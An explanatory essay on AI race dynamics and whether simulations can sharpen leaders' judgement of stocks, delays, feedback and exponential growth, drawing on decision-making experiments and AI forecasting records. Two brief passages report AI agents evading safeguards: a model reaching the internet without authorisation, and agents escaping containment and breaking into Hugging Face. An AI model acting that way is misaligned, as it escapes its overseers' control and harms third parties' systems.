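# Can interactive simulations improve leaders' intuitions about AI race and deployment dynamics?

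## What is an AI race, and what would a good intuition about it be?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each speed up the development or release of artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Firms that improve similar products, each at the pace it thinks best, make up an ordinary market, which becomes a race once each firm goes faster than it would without the others.

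At the end of 2026, the race has few competitors. The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Chinese companies are some way behind, and the US and Chinese governments both treat the outcome as a national concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reckons the American developers are usually only months apart, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). With gaps that narrow, delaying by even a few weeks is a serious decision.

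Leaders in this position keep meeting the same choices. They must decide how fast to build the next model, how long to test it and when to deploy it, which means putting it into use either with the public or inside the company. Governments must decide when to regulate. The second half of 2026 supplied cases of all of these:

- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of data, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports.
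- In August OpenAI said that it would slow work on its model Astra because of cybersecurity worries. It released Astra in early September.
- Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help build better ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. That is a deployment decision, though no customer will notice it.
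- Anthropic's executives asked for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, answered calls for a slowdown by saying that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the dilemma behind these choices, in which a developer can either slow down and risk falling behind or press ahead and risk losing control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed the logic of the race that September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

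### Stocks, flows, delays and feedback

The vocabulary for thinking about an AI race comes from system dynamics, a method of modelling how things change when effects feed back into their causes. *System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001) briefly introduces the method and uses a bathtub to explain two of its basic terms.

The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and empties. The arithmetic is simple:

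stock at the end of the week = stock at the start + inflow during the week − outflow during the week

Undiscovered security flaws in an AI company's software accumulate like water in a bathtub. New code adds flaws, and testing removes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company adds 100 flaws a week and finds 80, so the stock grows by 20 a week. If the company becomes more careful and adds only 90, a chart of new flaws will show a drop, but the stock will still grow by 10 a week. People find this hard to see, even with an actual bathtub. According to 爱范儿, Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That figure counts the flaws removed and doesn't show how many remain.

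Stocks can also outlast the race that built them up. Sterman gives the example of the Cold War, when the nuclear powers made more than 250 tons of weapons-grade plutonium, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are somewhat similar once a developer has published them or a thief has copied them, because the copies can't be recalled.

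How large the American lead over China appears depends partly on whether it is measured in time or in computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, finds that the lead in time is much shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China and concludes that it has room to slow down. Both could be right about the quantity they measured.

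A delay is the time between an action and its effect, or between an event and its discovery. Someone using an unfamiliar shower may keep turning up the heat because the water is still cold, then suddenly find it too hot. In AI development, a company that cuts a month of testing gains the month immediately. Any harm comes later, when an attacker finds a flaw that the testers would have found.

Feedback is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. In a reinforcing loop, the chain amplifies the original change. For example, one shop cuts its price, a competing shop cuts its price too, and the first cuts again. The AI race has the same structure, but developers cut testing time instead of prices. One developer shortens its tests to get ahead, a rival sees its own lead shrinking and shortens its tests too, and the first developer then has another reason to hurry.

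A separate reinforcing loop runs inside each company, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic deliberately slows this loop with its 14-day wait, which has more effect the faster the loop runs. If one generation of models takes six months to produce the next, two extra weeks lengthen the cycle by about 8 per cent. If the cycle ever shrank to two weeks, the same rule would double it. Researchers can keep working with the older model while they wait, so the real effect is presumably smaller. Amodei presents the rule as a small first step towards a speed limit, and the delay is indeed small at the current pace.

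A balancing loop counteracts change, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room. AI development has these loops too. An OpenAI model in internal use got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and the company responded by delaying training of its most powerful models. The worrying feature is that the loops that speed up development seem to act quickly, while at least some of those that slow it down act only after something has gone wrong. Sterman argues that once several loops interact, nobody can reliably work out the result by intuition, so simulation is needed.

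### Three kinds of intuition

An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind immediately, without calculation. "Good intuition about an AI race" could mean several abilities, and a person may have one without the others.

A leader might have an intuition for how quantities will change, such as whether flaws are accumulating, how soon a quantity that doubles every few months becomes unmanageable, or how much of a lead a six-week delay uses up. These judgements have right answers, at least inside a model, so someone can score them.

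Leaders also have to guess how rivals will respond. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed in public. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, still found it hard to imagine companies holding back while unsure that their competitors would do the same, and one venture capitalist read the appeal as an attempt to concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. The reaction in China's state-run press was colder. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted experts who said both American camps wanted to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the companies' appeal to a wish to keep their market dominance. Press reactions don't establish what a government will decide, but these would have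 surprised an American executive who expected restraint to seem reassuring.

Even the direction of a rival's response is in dispute. Bessent assumes that China would use an American pause to pull ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a US-only slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies train their systems partly on the output of American models and would have weaker ones to learn from or steal. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. The policy a leader chooses depends heavily on which of these views seems obvious to them.

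A good intuition also includes knowing what to do in a crisis. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development in response. People in that position have to decide quickly what to shut down, whom to call and how far to trust the first reports. This skill has little to do with projecting a growth curve, and someone could be excellent at managing a crisis that they caused by misjudging growth.

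### When practice produces reliable intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), is probably the most useful account of when to trust such judgements. Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of intuition, and Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as the commanders of fire crews. They report that they expected to disagree but mostly didn't.

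Kahneman and Klein both adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is nothing more than recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer. Klein's fire commanders usually considered a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could pick out infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman's own intuition was less reliable when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

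Two conditions separate these cases. First, the environment must be regular enough that cues in it reliably go with particular outcomes. Kahneman and Klein call such an environment "high-validity". Second, the learner must have had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Poker and warfare are uncertain but still count as high-validity, because better moves reliably improve the odds. Long-range political forecasting doesn't, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. People can't use their confidence to tell the cases apart, because false intuitions feel just like sound ones.

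Some parts of an AI race meet the first condition. Accumulation is completely regular, because flaws, chips and water all add up in the same way, even when nobody knows the right numbers. The behaviour of a few rivals over the next few months may be about as predictable as that of an opponent at cards. Predicting the state of the world ten years after a decision to deploy looks much more like the forecasting Tetlock studied.

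The second condition is almost entirely unmet. The race happens once, so nobody gets a second try at the same decision, and the consequences arrive late. Delay alone severely impairs learning. Sterman cites a study in which firms took a few months to halve defects in simple processes with short cycles, but several years in processes like product development. A leader who shortens testing and sees no problems for six months learns that shorter testing is fine, which may be false.

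Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. An executive who is certain that rivals will never slow down can make his own prediction come true in a similar way. He speeds up, they respond, and he takes their response as proof. Sterman adds that people tend to blame others' character for behaviour that the situation would produce in almost anyone. People can still be at fault for how they act in such a situation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of irresponsible racing, and he may have been right. But a leader who sees only bad character in rivals will expect a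 change of personnel to end the race, and it might well not.

Simulation can supply the missing second condition, because a model can run through ten years in an hour, show the consequences at once, and let the player try again with a different choice. It can't supply the first, because the feedback is about the model, not the world. Sterman cautions that simulations are not tools for predicting the future, and describes them as virtual worlds in which managers can practise and experiment. If the virtual world is wrong in the respects that matter, practice in it will produce confident people with bad instincts, like the physician on the ward.

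### Simulators, wargames and tabletop exercises

A simulator is a computer model that lets a user make repeated decisions and shows the consequences it calculates. In a simulator of an AI race, the user might choose how many weeks to test each AI model, watch the number of undiscovered flaws and the gap with a rival change over several simulated years, and then start over.

In a wargame, people play opposing sides and their decisions change what happens next. Deciding the outcome of each move is called adjudication, and it may rest on fixed rules, a model or the judgement of whoever runs the game.

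A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion or role-play, usually lasting a few hours, in which participants respond to a developing scenario. The facilitator typically introduces each new event, such as a leaked report or a call from a regulator, and asks the group what it would do.

Simulators seem suited to building a feel for quantities, wargames a sense of how rivals respond, and tabletop exercises the ability to handle a crisis. Kahneman and Klein give a reason to expect little spillover between these skills. They think experts are usually skilled at only some of the tasks in their field. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters who predict temperature well have more trouble with hail. Similarly, a minister who has mastered a simulator has learned about stocks and delays, but perhaps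 nothing about how Beijing would respond. Wargames give players quick feedback from real people, but seldom from the people they will actually face.

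## How badly do people misjudge stocks, delays and feedback?

Training leaders to judge stocks and delays is of little use unless people judge them badly without training. Researchers have tested this since the 1980s, mostly on students at good universities and always with systems far simpler than an AI race. People score so low that researchers now mainly disagree about the cause.

### Bathtubs and department stores

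The simplest tests use a bathtub. In *Bathtub dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a tub and graphs of the water running in and out, and asked them to sketch how the amount of water changed. The flows followed simple patterns, but fewer than half of the students answered correctly.

A later test uses shoppers instead of water. A graph shows, as two lines, how many people enter and leave a department store each minute for half an hour. Participants say when the most people entered, when the most left, when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. They can also answer that the graph doesn't contain enough information.

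Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, gave this department store task to 173 people starting a graduate course at the MIT Sloan School of Management. The group was well prepared for it. All had studied calculus, 71 per cent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 40 per cent already had a graduate degree.

The same researchers made a 12-minute version short enough to work through by hand. Participants got the numbers in the first three columns below, and the last two columns show the working.

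| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Change | People in store, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

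People can answer without calculating the running total. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two flows become equal, around minute 7. After that it empties. It gains 12 people before the peak and loses 24 afterwards, so it is emptiest at the end.

The store gains people fastest at minute 2, but it keeps filling for another four minutes. Minute 2 is therefore a tempting wrong answer, and so is minute 9, when the store loses people fastest.

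On the 30-minute version, 96 per cent of the MIT group correctly said when the most people entered the store and 95 per cent when the most left, so nearly all of them could read the graph. But only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The most common mistakes were choosing the minute with the greatest net inflow as the fullest moment (29 per cent) and the minute with the greatest net outflow as the emptiest (30 per cent).

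Cronin and colleagues call the general error stock-flow failure. They trace much of it to what they call the correlation heuristic, the false assumption that a stock follows the same pattern over time as its inflow or net inflow. To test this, they asked another 282 students from the same course to draw the number of people in the store for one of eight pairs of flows. Overall, 54 per cent drew the right shape. With constant flows 83 per cent did, but with an S-shaped inflow and a constant outflow only 19 per cent did. Of the wrong drawings, 71 per cent copied the shape of the inflow or net inflow.

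The shortcut does work in one case, which may be why it survives. If the net inflow grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the stock it feeds is e^(gt)/g, which has the same shape. Suppose the number of AI chips that companies install each month keeps growing by a constant percentage. The total then settles into growth at the same percentage, and someone who mixes up the two curves will still describe it correctly. When monthly installations level off or fall, the total keeps rising, and the shortcut fails. A leader in a booming industry could use the wrong rule for years without being caught out. (People also tend to underestimate exponential growth itself, but that is a separate error.)

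### The same mistake about the climate

The carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock that emissions add to and natural removal drains. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) asked graduate students at MIT about this stock at a time when greenhouse gas emissions were about twice as large as removal. Most of the students wrongly believed that the concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal.

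If removal stays the same, emissions must fall by half before the concentration stops rising. Undiscovered flaws in a company's software also keep accumulating, even when fewer are introduced, as long as new ones are added faster than existing ones are found.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney think this error helps to explain why most Americans in opinion surveys called climate change a serious risk but were content to put off large emissions cuts until there was more evidence of harm. Waiting is sensible if the harm stops soon after the emissions do, but not if the stock takes decades to drain. The students' answers fit that explanation without proving it, because people can also prefer to wait for other reasons, such as the cost of acting. An AI company that plans to test more if problems turn up is also following a wait-and-see policy, and whether that is sensible depends on how quickly it can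 find and fix the flaws it has already let accumulate.

### The Beer Distribution Game

The Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed for management students, makes people run a system with delays themselves, whereas a bathtub doesn't react to the person watching it.

Four players sit along a board as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory of one beer company. Pennies stand for cases of beer. Each week a player takes in the beer that has arrived, ships what the next player down the chain has ordered, writes down what is left, and decides how much to order from the next player up. The factory brews beer instead of ordering it. Orders and shipments both take time, so a case arrives at least three weeks after it is ordered, and later if the supplier has run out.

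Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar a week. Each player puts a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it. Players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers want four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end of the game.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 of these games, with 44 players, mostly students and business executives. He had records of 48 games but excluded those with too many bookkeeping errors, which if anything favoured the more competent teams. The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark.

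Calling the result "ten times the optimum" would be imprecise, because the true optimum for this game is too complicated to calculate. For his benchmark, Sterman had a computer follow a simple ordering rule with the best settings he could find, using only the information the human players had. A perfect player might have done better, so "ten times" may understate the gap.

Nearly every team went through the same cycle. Stocks fell along the chain, players ordered more, and backlogs grew to an average maximum of 35 cases, usually between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer they had ordered arrived all at once, and inventories climbed to an average peak of 40 cases. Orders also swung more widely further up the chain. Customers never asked for more than eight cases a week, but factory orders peaked at an average of 32.

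### The ordering rule

A short formula reproduces most of what the players did:

order = max(0, expected demand + a × (S′ − S − b × goods on order))

- Expected demand is the player's forecast of the orders that will come in, which the player revises as new orders arrive.
- S is the inventory on hand. S′ is the target, which covers the inventory that the player wants plus whatever part of the goods on order the player takes into account.
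- a is the fraction of any shortfall that the player tries to make good in one week.
- b is the fraction of the goods on order that the player takes into account.
- The maximum is there because nobody can order less than nothing.

Suppose a player expects to sell 8 cases and has a target of 20, with 4 on hand and 12 on order. The player orders enough to cover expected sales plus half of any shortfall (a = 0.5). A player who counts everything on order (b = 1) sees a shortfall of 4 and orders 8 + 2 = 10 cases. A player who ignores what is on order (b = 0) sees a shortfall of 16 and orders 8 + 8 = 16. The next week, most of the beer still hasn't arrived, and the second player over-orders again.

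The best settings were 1 for both a and b. Sterman estimated the values that best fitted each player's decisions, and b averaged 0.34, so the typical player behaved as if about two-thirds of the beer on its way didn't exist. Only 5 of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of what they had ordered. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who keeps ordering meals because the first hasn't arrived yet.

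Two factories from different games show the effect of a low b. The factory player on the Grizzly team had a b of zero and an a of 0.65. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and it later had 69 surplus cases in inventory. On the Suds team, the distributor raised its orders even more, to 50 cases. But the factory player counted everything already on order and corrected only 35 per cent of the gap each week. As a result, the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

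The formula accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in an average player's orders, though Sterman doesn't suppose that players calculated it. He also doubts that managers in real firms forget what they have ordered. He suspects the problem arises across whole markets, where a firm knows its own pending orders but not its competitors', and he lists electronic components and commercial construction among the unstable markets. AI companies that buy chips and build data centres may be in the same position, because each can see today's shortage but has to guess how much capacity its rivals have on the way.

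After the game, players sketched what they thought the customers had done. Most drew a big wave, with demand rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. Some refused to believe the real figures. The players had caused the wave themselves but blamed the customers, and many concluded that they needed better demand forecasts. This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who hopes leaders will learn about a race by taking part in it.

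### One player, full information

The other three players make Beer Game results harder to interpret. Some over-ordering could be a reasonable response to partners who order erratically, and nobody can run a factory well if the distributor orders 20 cases one week and 5 a few weeks later.

In the experiment reported in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989), 49 people each managed, alone, the sector of a simulated economy that makes machines. The screen displayed every quantity, including undelivered orders, and there was no time limit. Orders from outside that sector rose once, from 450 to 500 units per period, and stayed there. Making machines takes machines, so a player who ordered more capacity also added to the backlog that the capacity was meant to clear.

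The score was the average gap between the production that customers wanted and what the industry could make. The optimal score was 19, and players averaged 591. Excluding one game that scored 8,229, the average was still 432, about 23 times the optimum. The best player scored 78. In a typical game, total demand rose by 10 per cent and the player pushed capacity from 500 to more than 1,600 units, then let it fall too far and started a second cycle. Only four players brought the system back into balance before the game ended.

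These ratios look worse than the Beer Game's partly because the benchmark is stricter. Sterman grants that the optimal path is too hard for a person to work out, and that it is counterintuitive because it requires cutting orders while the shortage is at its worst. But most players fell far short of it, and kept the economy swinging for simulated decades while nothing outside it was changing.

Both games combine delays and feedback. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, separated the two by varying each one. An earlier report by Diehl (1989), *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, describes the set-up. Participants try to keep a stock on target, but their actions change the stock directly and also change the disturbance that keeps pushing it off target. The experimenters set how strong this side effect was and how long it took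 to appear. Participants did worse when the side effect was stronger and when the delay was longer.

Holding a lead over a rival has the same structure, because speeding up widens the lead immediately but the rival's response narrows it later. If the result carries over, leaders' judgment will be worst when rivals react strongly and after a long delay.

### Are the graphs to blame?

The bathtub and department store tasks have a weakness that the games don't share. Almost all of them present flows as lines on a graph, and few people see such graphs outside a classroom. Perhaps everyone knows how a bathtub fills, but people misread the graph. If so, a better picture would fix this particular error without a simulator.

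*Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* (Fischer and Degen, 2012) reports on 277 people aged 18 to 75, from varied educational and professional backgrounds. About 80 per cent of participants solved the problems when they were presented only in words. Small changes, such as stating the stock's starting level, also cut the error rate considerably.

That last change may matter more than it seems. In the MIT study, 17 per cent of participants said they couldn't determine from the graph when the store was fullest, and 25 per cent said the same about when it was emptiest. Some may have thought they needed to know how many people were in the store at the start. That is a mistake, but a different and milder one than believing a store is fullest when it is filling fastest.

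*Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking* reports that people perform better when drawings show each flow as an amount of stock per unit of time.

Cronin and colleagues tested whether a different display would remove the error. They gave the 12-minute version to another class at MIT as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text. On the question about the fullest moment, 52 per cent answered correctly with the line graph, 69 per cent with bars, 54 per cent with the table and 47 per cent with the text. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only the advantage of bars over lines came close. The display had a clearer effect on which mistake people made. Among those who got the question wrong, 44 per cent of the line-graph group chose the minute of greatest net inflow, against 3 per cent of the table group. That peak is harder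 to find in a table than on a line graph, so most of the table group's wrong answers were that the fullest moment could not be determined.

The failure of the text version does not necessarily contradict Fischer and Degen, because the MIT students read a paragraph that listed 24 numbers, minute by minute, and there are clearer ways to describe a bathtub in words.

A familiar story didn't help either. Cronin and colleagues told some undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University that the same graph was about water in a tub, or the distance between two cars, and found no significant difference. But only 13 people got the bathtub version, so only a very large improvement would have been statistically significant.

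Giving people an incentive to think did not help much either. The researchers told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as all their answers were right, or after an hour. On the first try, 16 per cent got the fullest moment right and 13 per cent the emptiest, no better than students without the incentive. An experimenter then marked their errors and had them try again. By the sixth attempt, 81 per cent had found the fullest moment and 84 per cent the emptiest, and the rest never did. Some of this progress may be simple elimination, since the graph offers only 30 minutes to choose from. The students had the quick, unambiguous feedback that is supposed to build intuition, but they learned only that an answer was wrong, not why.

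The errors that are hardest to blame on misreading a graph come from a warm-up exercise. Each minute for five minutes, ten people enter a store that starts empty and five leave, and the participant writes down how many are inside after each minute. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time. Almost none of those 18 succeeded on the department store questions that followed. The other 19 did better, but only 53 per cent of them could say when the store was fullest.

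Later work also counts against the narrowest version of the objection, that awkwardly shaped lines mislead people. Gonzalez (2017) varied the look of the flows while keeping the pattern of the stock the same, and found that the flows' graphical features were unrelated to the error. The basic failure is easy to reproduce, and *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation* did so with 400 participants.

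Fischer and Degen are probably right that the usual tests exaggerate how little people understand. Many people can say what happens when more comes in than goes out, if asked in plain words, but a good number of them fail to use that knowledge when they see the same facts in a chart. This is still a serious problem for leaders, who usually get the facts in charts, and the choice of chart can sway even people who make no arithmetical error. Spiller (2019) argues that people can draw different conclusions from the same data depending on whether it is presented as a stock or a flow. For example, a total can climb every month while the monthly additions shrink, so a board that sees only the total may think the problem is getting worse, while one that sees only the additions may think it is nearly over.

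To fix this, a company should plot the stock itself when it can be counted, as with installed chips or cash in the bank. It can't plot undiscovered flaws, because nobody can count them. A security team knows roughly how many flaws it found last month and how much new code it wrote, but it has to infer how many flaws remain, and people get that kind of inference wrong.

Better displays also seem to help little when a task involves delays and feedback. The beer players had pennies in front of them representing the cases in transit, and a written record of their orders. The machine makers could always see their undelivered orders on the screen. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, 2002) compared two ways of presenting the results of people's decisions. Participants' explanations showed that they knew what made the task complicated, but they couldn't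 cope with it under either format.

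## Do experts and leaders make these mistakes too, and do they misjudge the speed of AI?

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Ministers and chief executives have decades of practice that students lack, and if practice corrects these errors, leaders would gain little from a simulator. There is little evidence on whether it does, and most of that evidence concerns people much less senior.

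### Professionals and politicians

In the most direct test, Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, had 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, each manage an identical simulated, previously unfished stock of fish. Each participant had exclusive rights to the fish, which removed the motive economists usually blame for overfishing, that a crew that holds back leaves its fish for competitors. On average, participants still built 60 per cent too much fishing capacity and left the stock 15 per cent below its best level.

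Moxnes notes that real fisheries, in Norway and elsewhere, had also ended up with overcapacity. Those fleets faced competitors, so the resemblance doesn't show how much of their overcapacity came from misjudgement. But Moxnes's result suggests that fear of rivals may not explain every excess in an AI race, since some overbuilding might happen with no rival at all.

Evidence on business managers is weaker. Sterman's Beer Game players included executives, but his averages combine all players, so they don't show how the executives performed as a separate group.

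Political scientists have compared elites with the public more systematically, though on different questions. Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments that researchers had run in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens to compare their responses. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that only 19 of his 162 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and that this result survived many of their robustness tests. Kertzer attributes much of the remaining gap in attitudes to the elites' demographic makeup, and less of it to their expertise.

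I wouldn't read "no significant difference" as "the same", since samples of politicians tend to be small and only large differences show up in them. In *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Alex Hughes and David Victor (2013) criticize most such research for relying on students, and argue that highly experienced elites come closer to rational decision-making.

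Both could be right if experience helps only where it brings feedback. A senior negotiator finds out within days whether a bluff worked, but hardly anyone finds out that quickly whether they misjudged a stock that takes ten years to fill. So leaders may well be better than students at reading opponents but no better at judging how stocks build up. This is a guess, but it fits Kahneman and Klein's account of where skill comes from.

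Skill at reading opponents doesn't guarantee restraint, either. In five experiments, Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power when given the chance. Ideologues, politicians in very competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening were the most willing. Close competition and threatening opponents also describe an AI race fairly well.

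Research on stocks and delays has rarely tested cabinet ministers or the heads of large companies, the people who matter most here, presumably because they don't have time to take part.

### Exponential growth bias

AI is harder to judge than a bathtub with a steady tap because several of the quantities involved grow by a roughly constant percentage. People tend to underestimate such growth, an error known as exponential growth bias.

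Suppose a quantity doubles every four months. It goes from 1 to 8 in the first year and from 8 to 64 in the second. Someone who expects the second year to repeat the first year's increase of 7 predicts 15, less than a quarter of the true figure. The error in timing is larger. If trouble starts at 64, this person, at the end of the first year, divides the remaining 56 by 7 a year and expects trouble in eight years instead of one.

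Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) ran the first well-known experiments, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. They showed people a rising series, as numbers or a graph, and asked them to predict a later value. It wasn't unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growth processes improved the answers, so a briefing may not fix the problem.

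The bias is also associated with harmful behaviour outside the laboratory. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even after controlling for many other differences between households. That finding is a correlation, but *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) came closer to showing cause. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans tended to think the virus was spreading linearly. When the researchers instructed people to avoid this error, their estimates improved and they supported distancing more strongly.

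The pandemic result is more encouraging than the 1975 result, but it concerned a single growth process that was in the news every day, and improving an estimate is easier than getting it right.

### How far AI forecasts have missed

Unlike laboratory experiments, AI forecasting provides a public record of predictions by informed people about a fast-growing system. The record includes predictions by superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses this term mostly for people who finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

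In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including some short-range questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later assessed their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI, covering its scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the date it would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters gave the four outcomes probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 per cent, and the experts gave them 21.4, 25, 43.5 and 8.6 per cent.

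The forecasters' errors on the four outcomes were closer to one large miss than to four separate ones, because all four outcomes resulted from language models improving faster than expected. Treating the outcomes as independent therefore exaggerates the error. On that assumption, the superforecasters' figures imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' figures imply about 1 in 500.

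Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such a formula.

People who work close to AI seem to learn from their forecasting errors. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and experts and superforecasters both guessed too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating the scores.

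The largest miss came in mathematics. In late 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In late summer 2025, the experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one at 10 per cent by 2027 and 20 per cent by 2030.

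On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians had checked it by the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Just before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus had pointed to a proof in 2035, and as recently as July they had pointed to the 2040s (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Some of those predictions were out of date, because forecasters don't keep updating them.

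Traders on a prediction market then moved in the other direction. Within a week, they raised the odds that P versus NP, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, would be settled before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction, though he thinks 5 per cent was too low.

Relying on an AI forecast wouldn't have helped in this case. AI systems now generally forecast about as well as human professionals, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the professionals ahead by a margin too small to be meaningful. But when asked, Claude gave such an effort a 0.05 per cent chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days.

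### Forecasts that ran too fast

Not every error points the same way. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, took a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter, and forecast where things would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
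|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% with OpenAI's new o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
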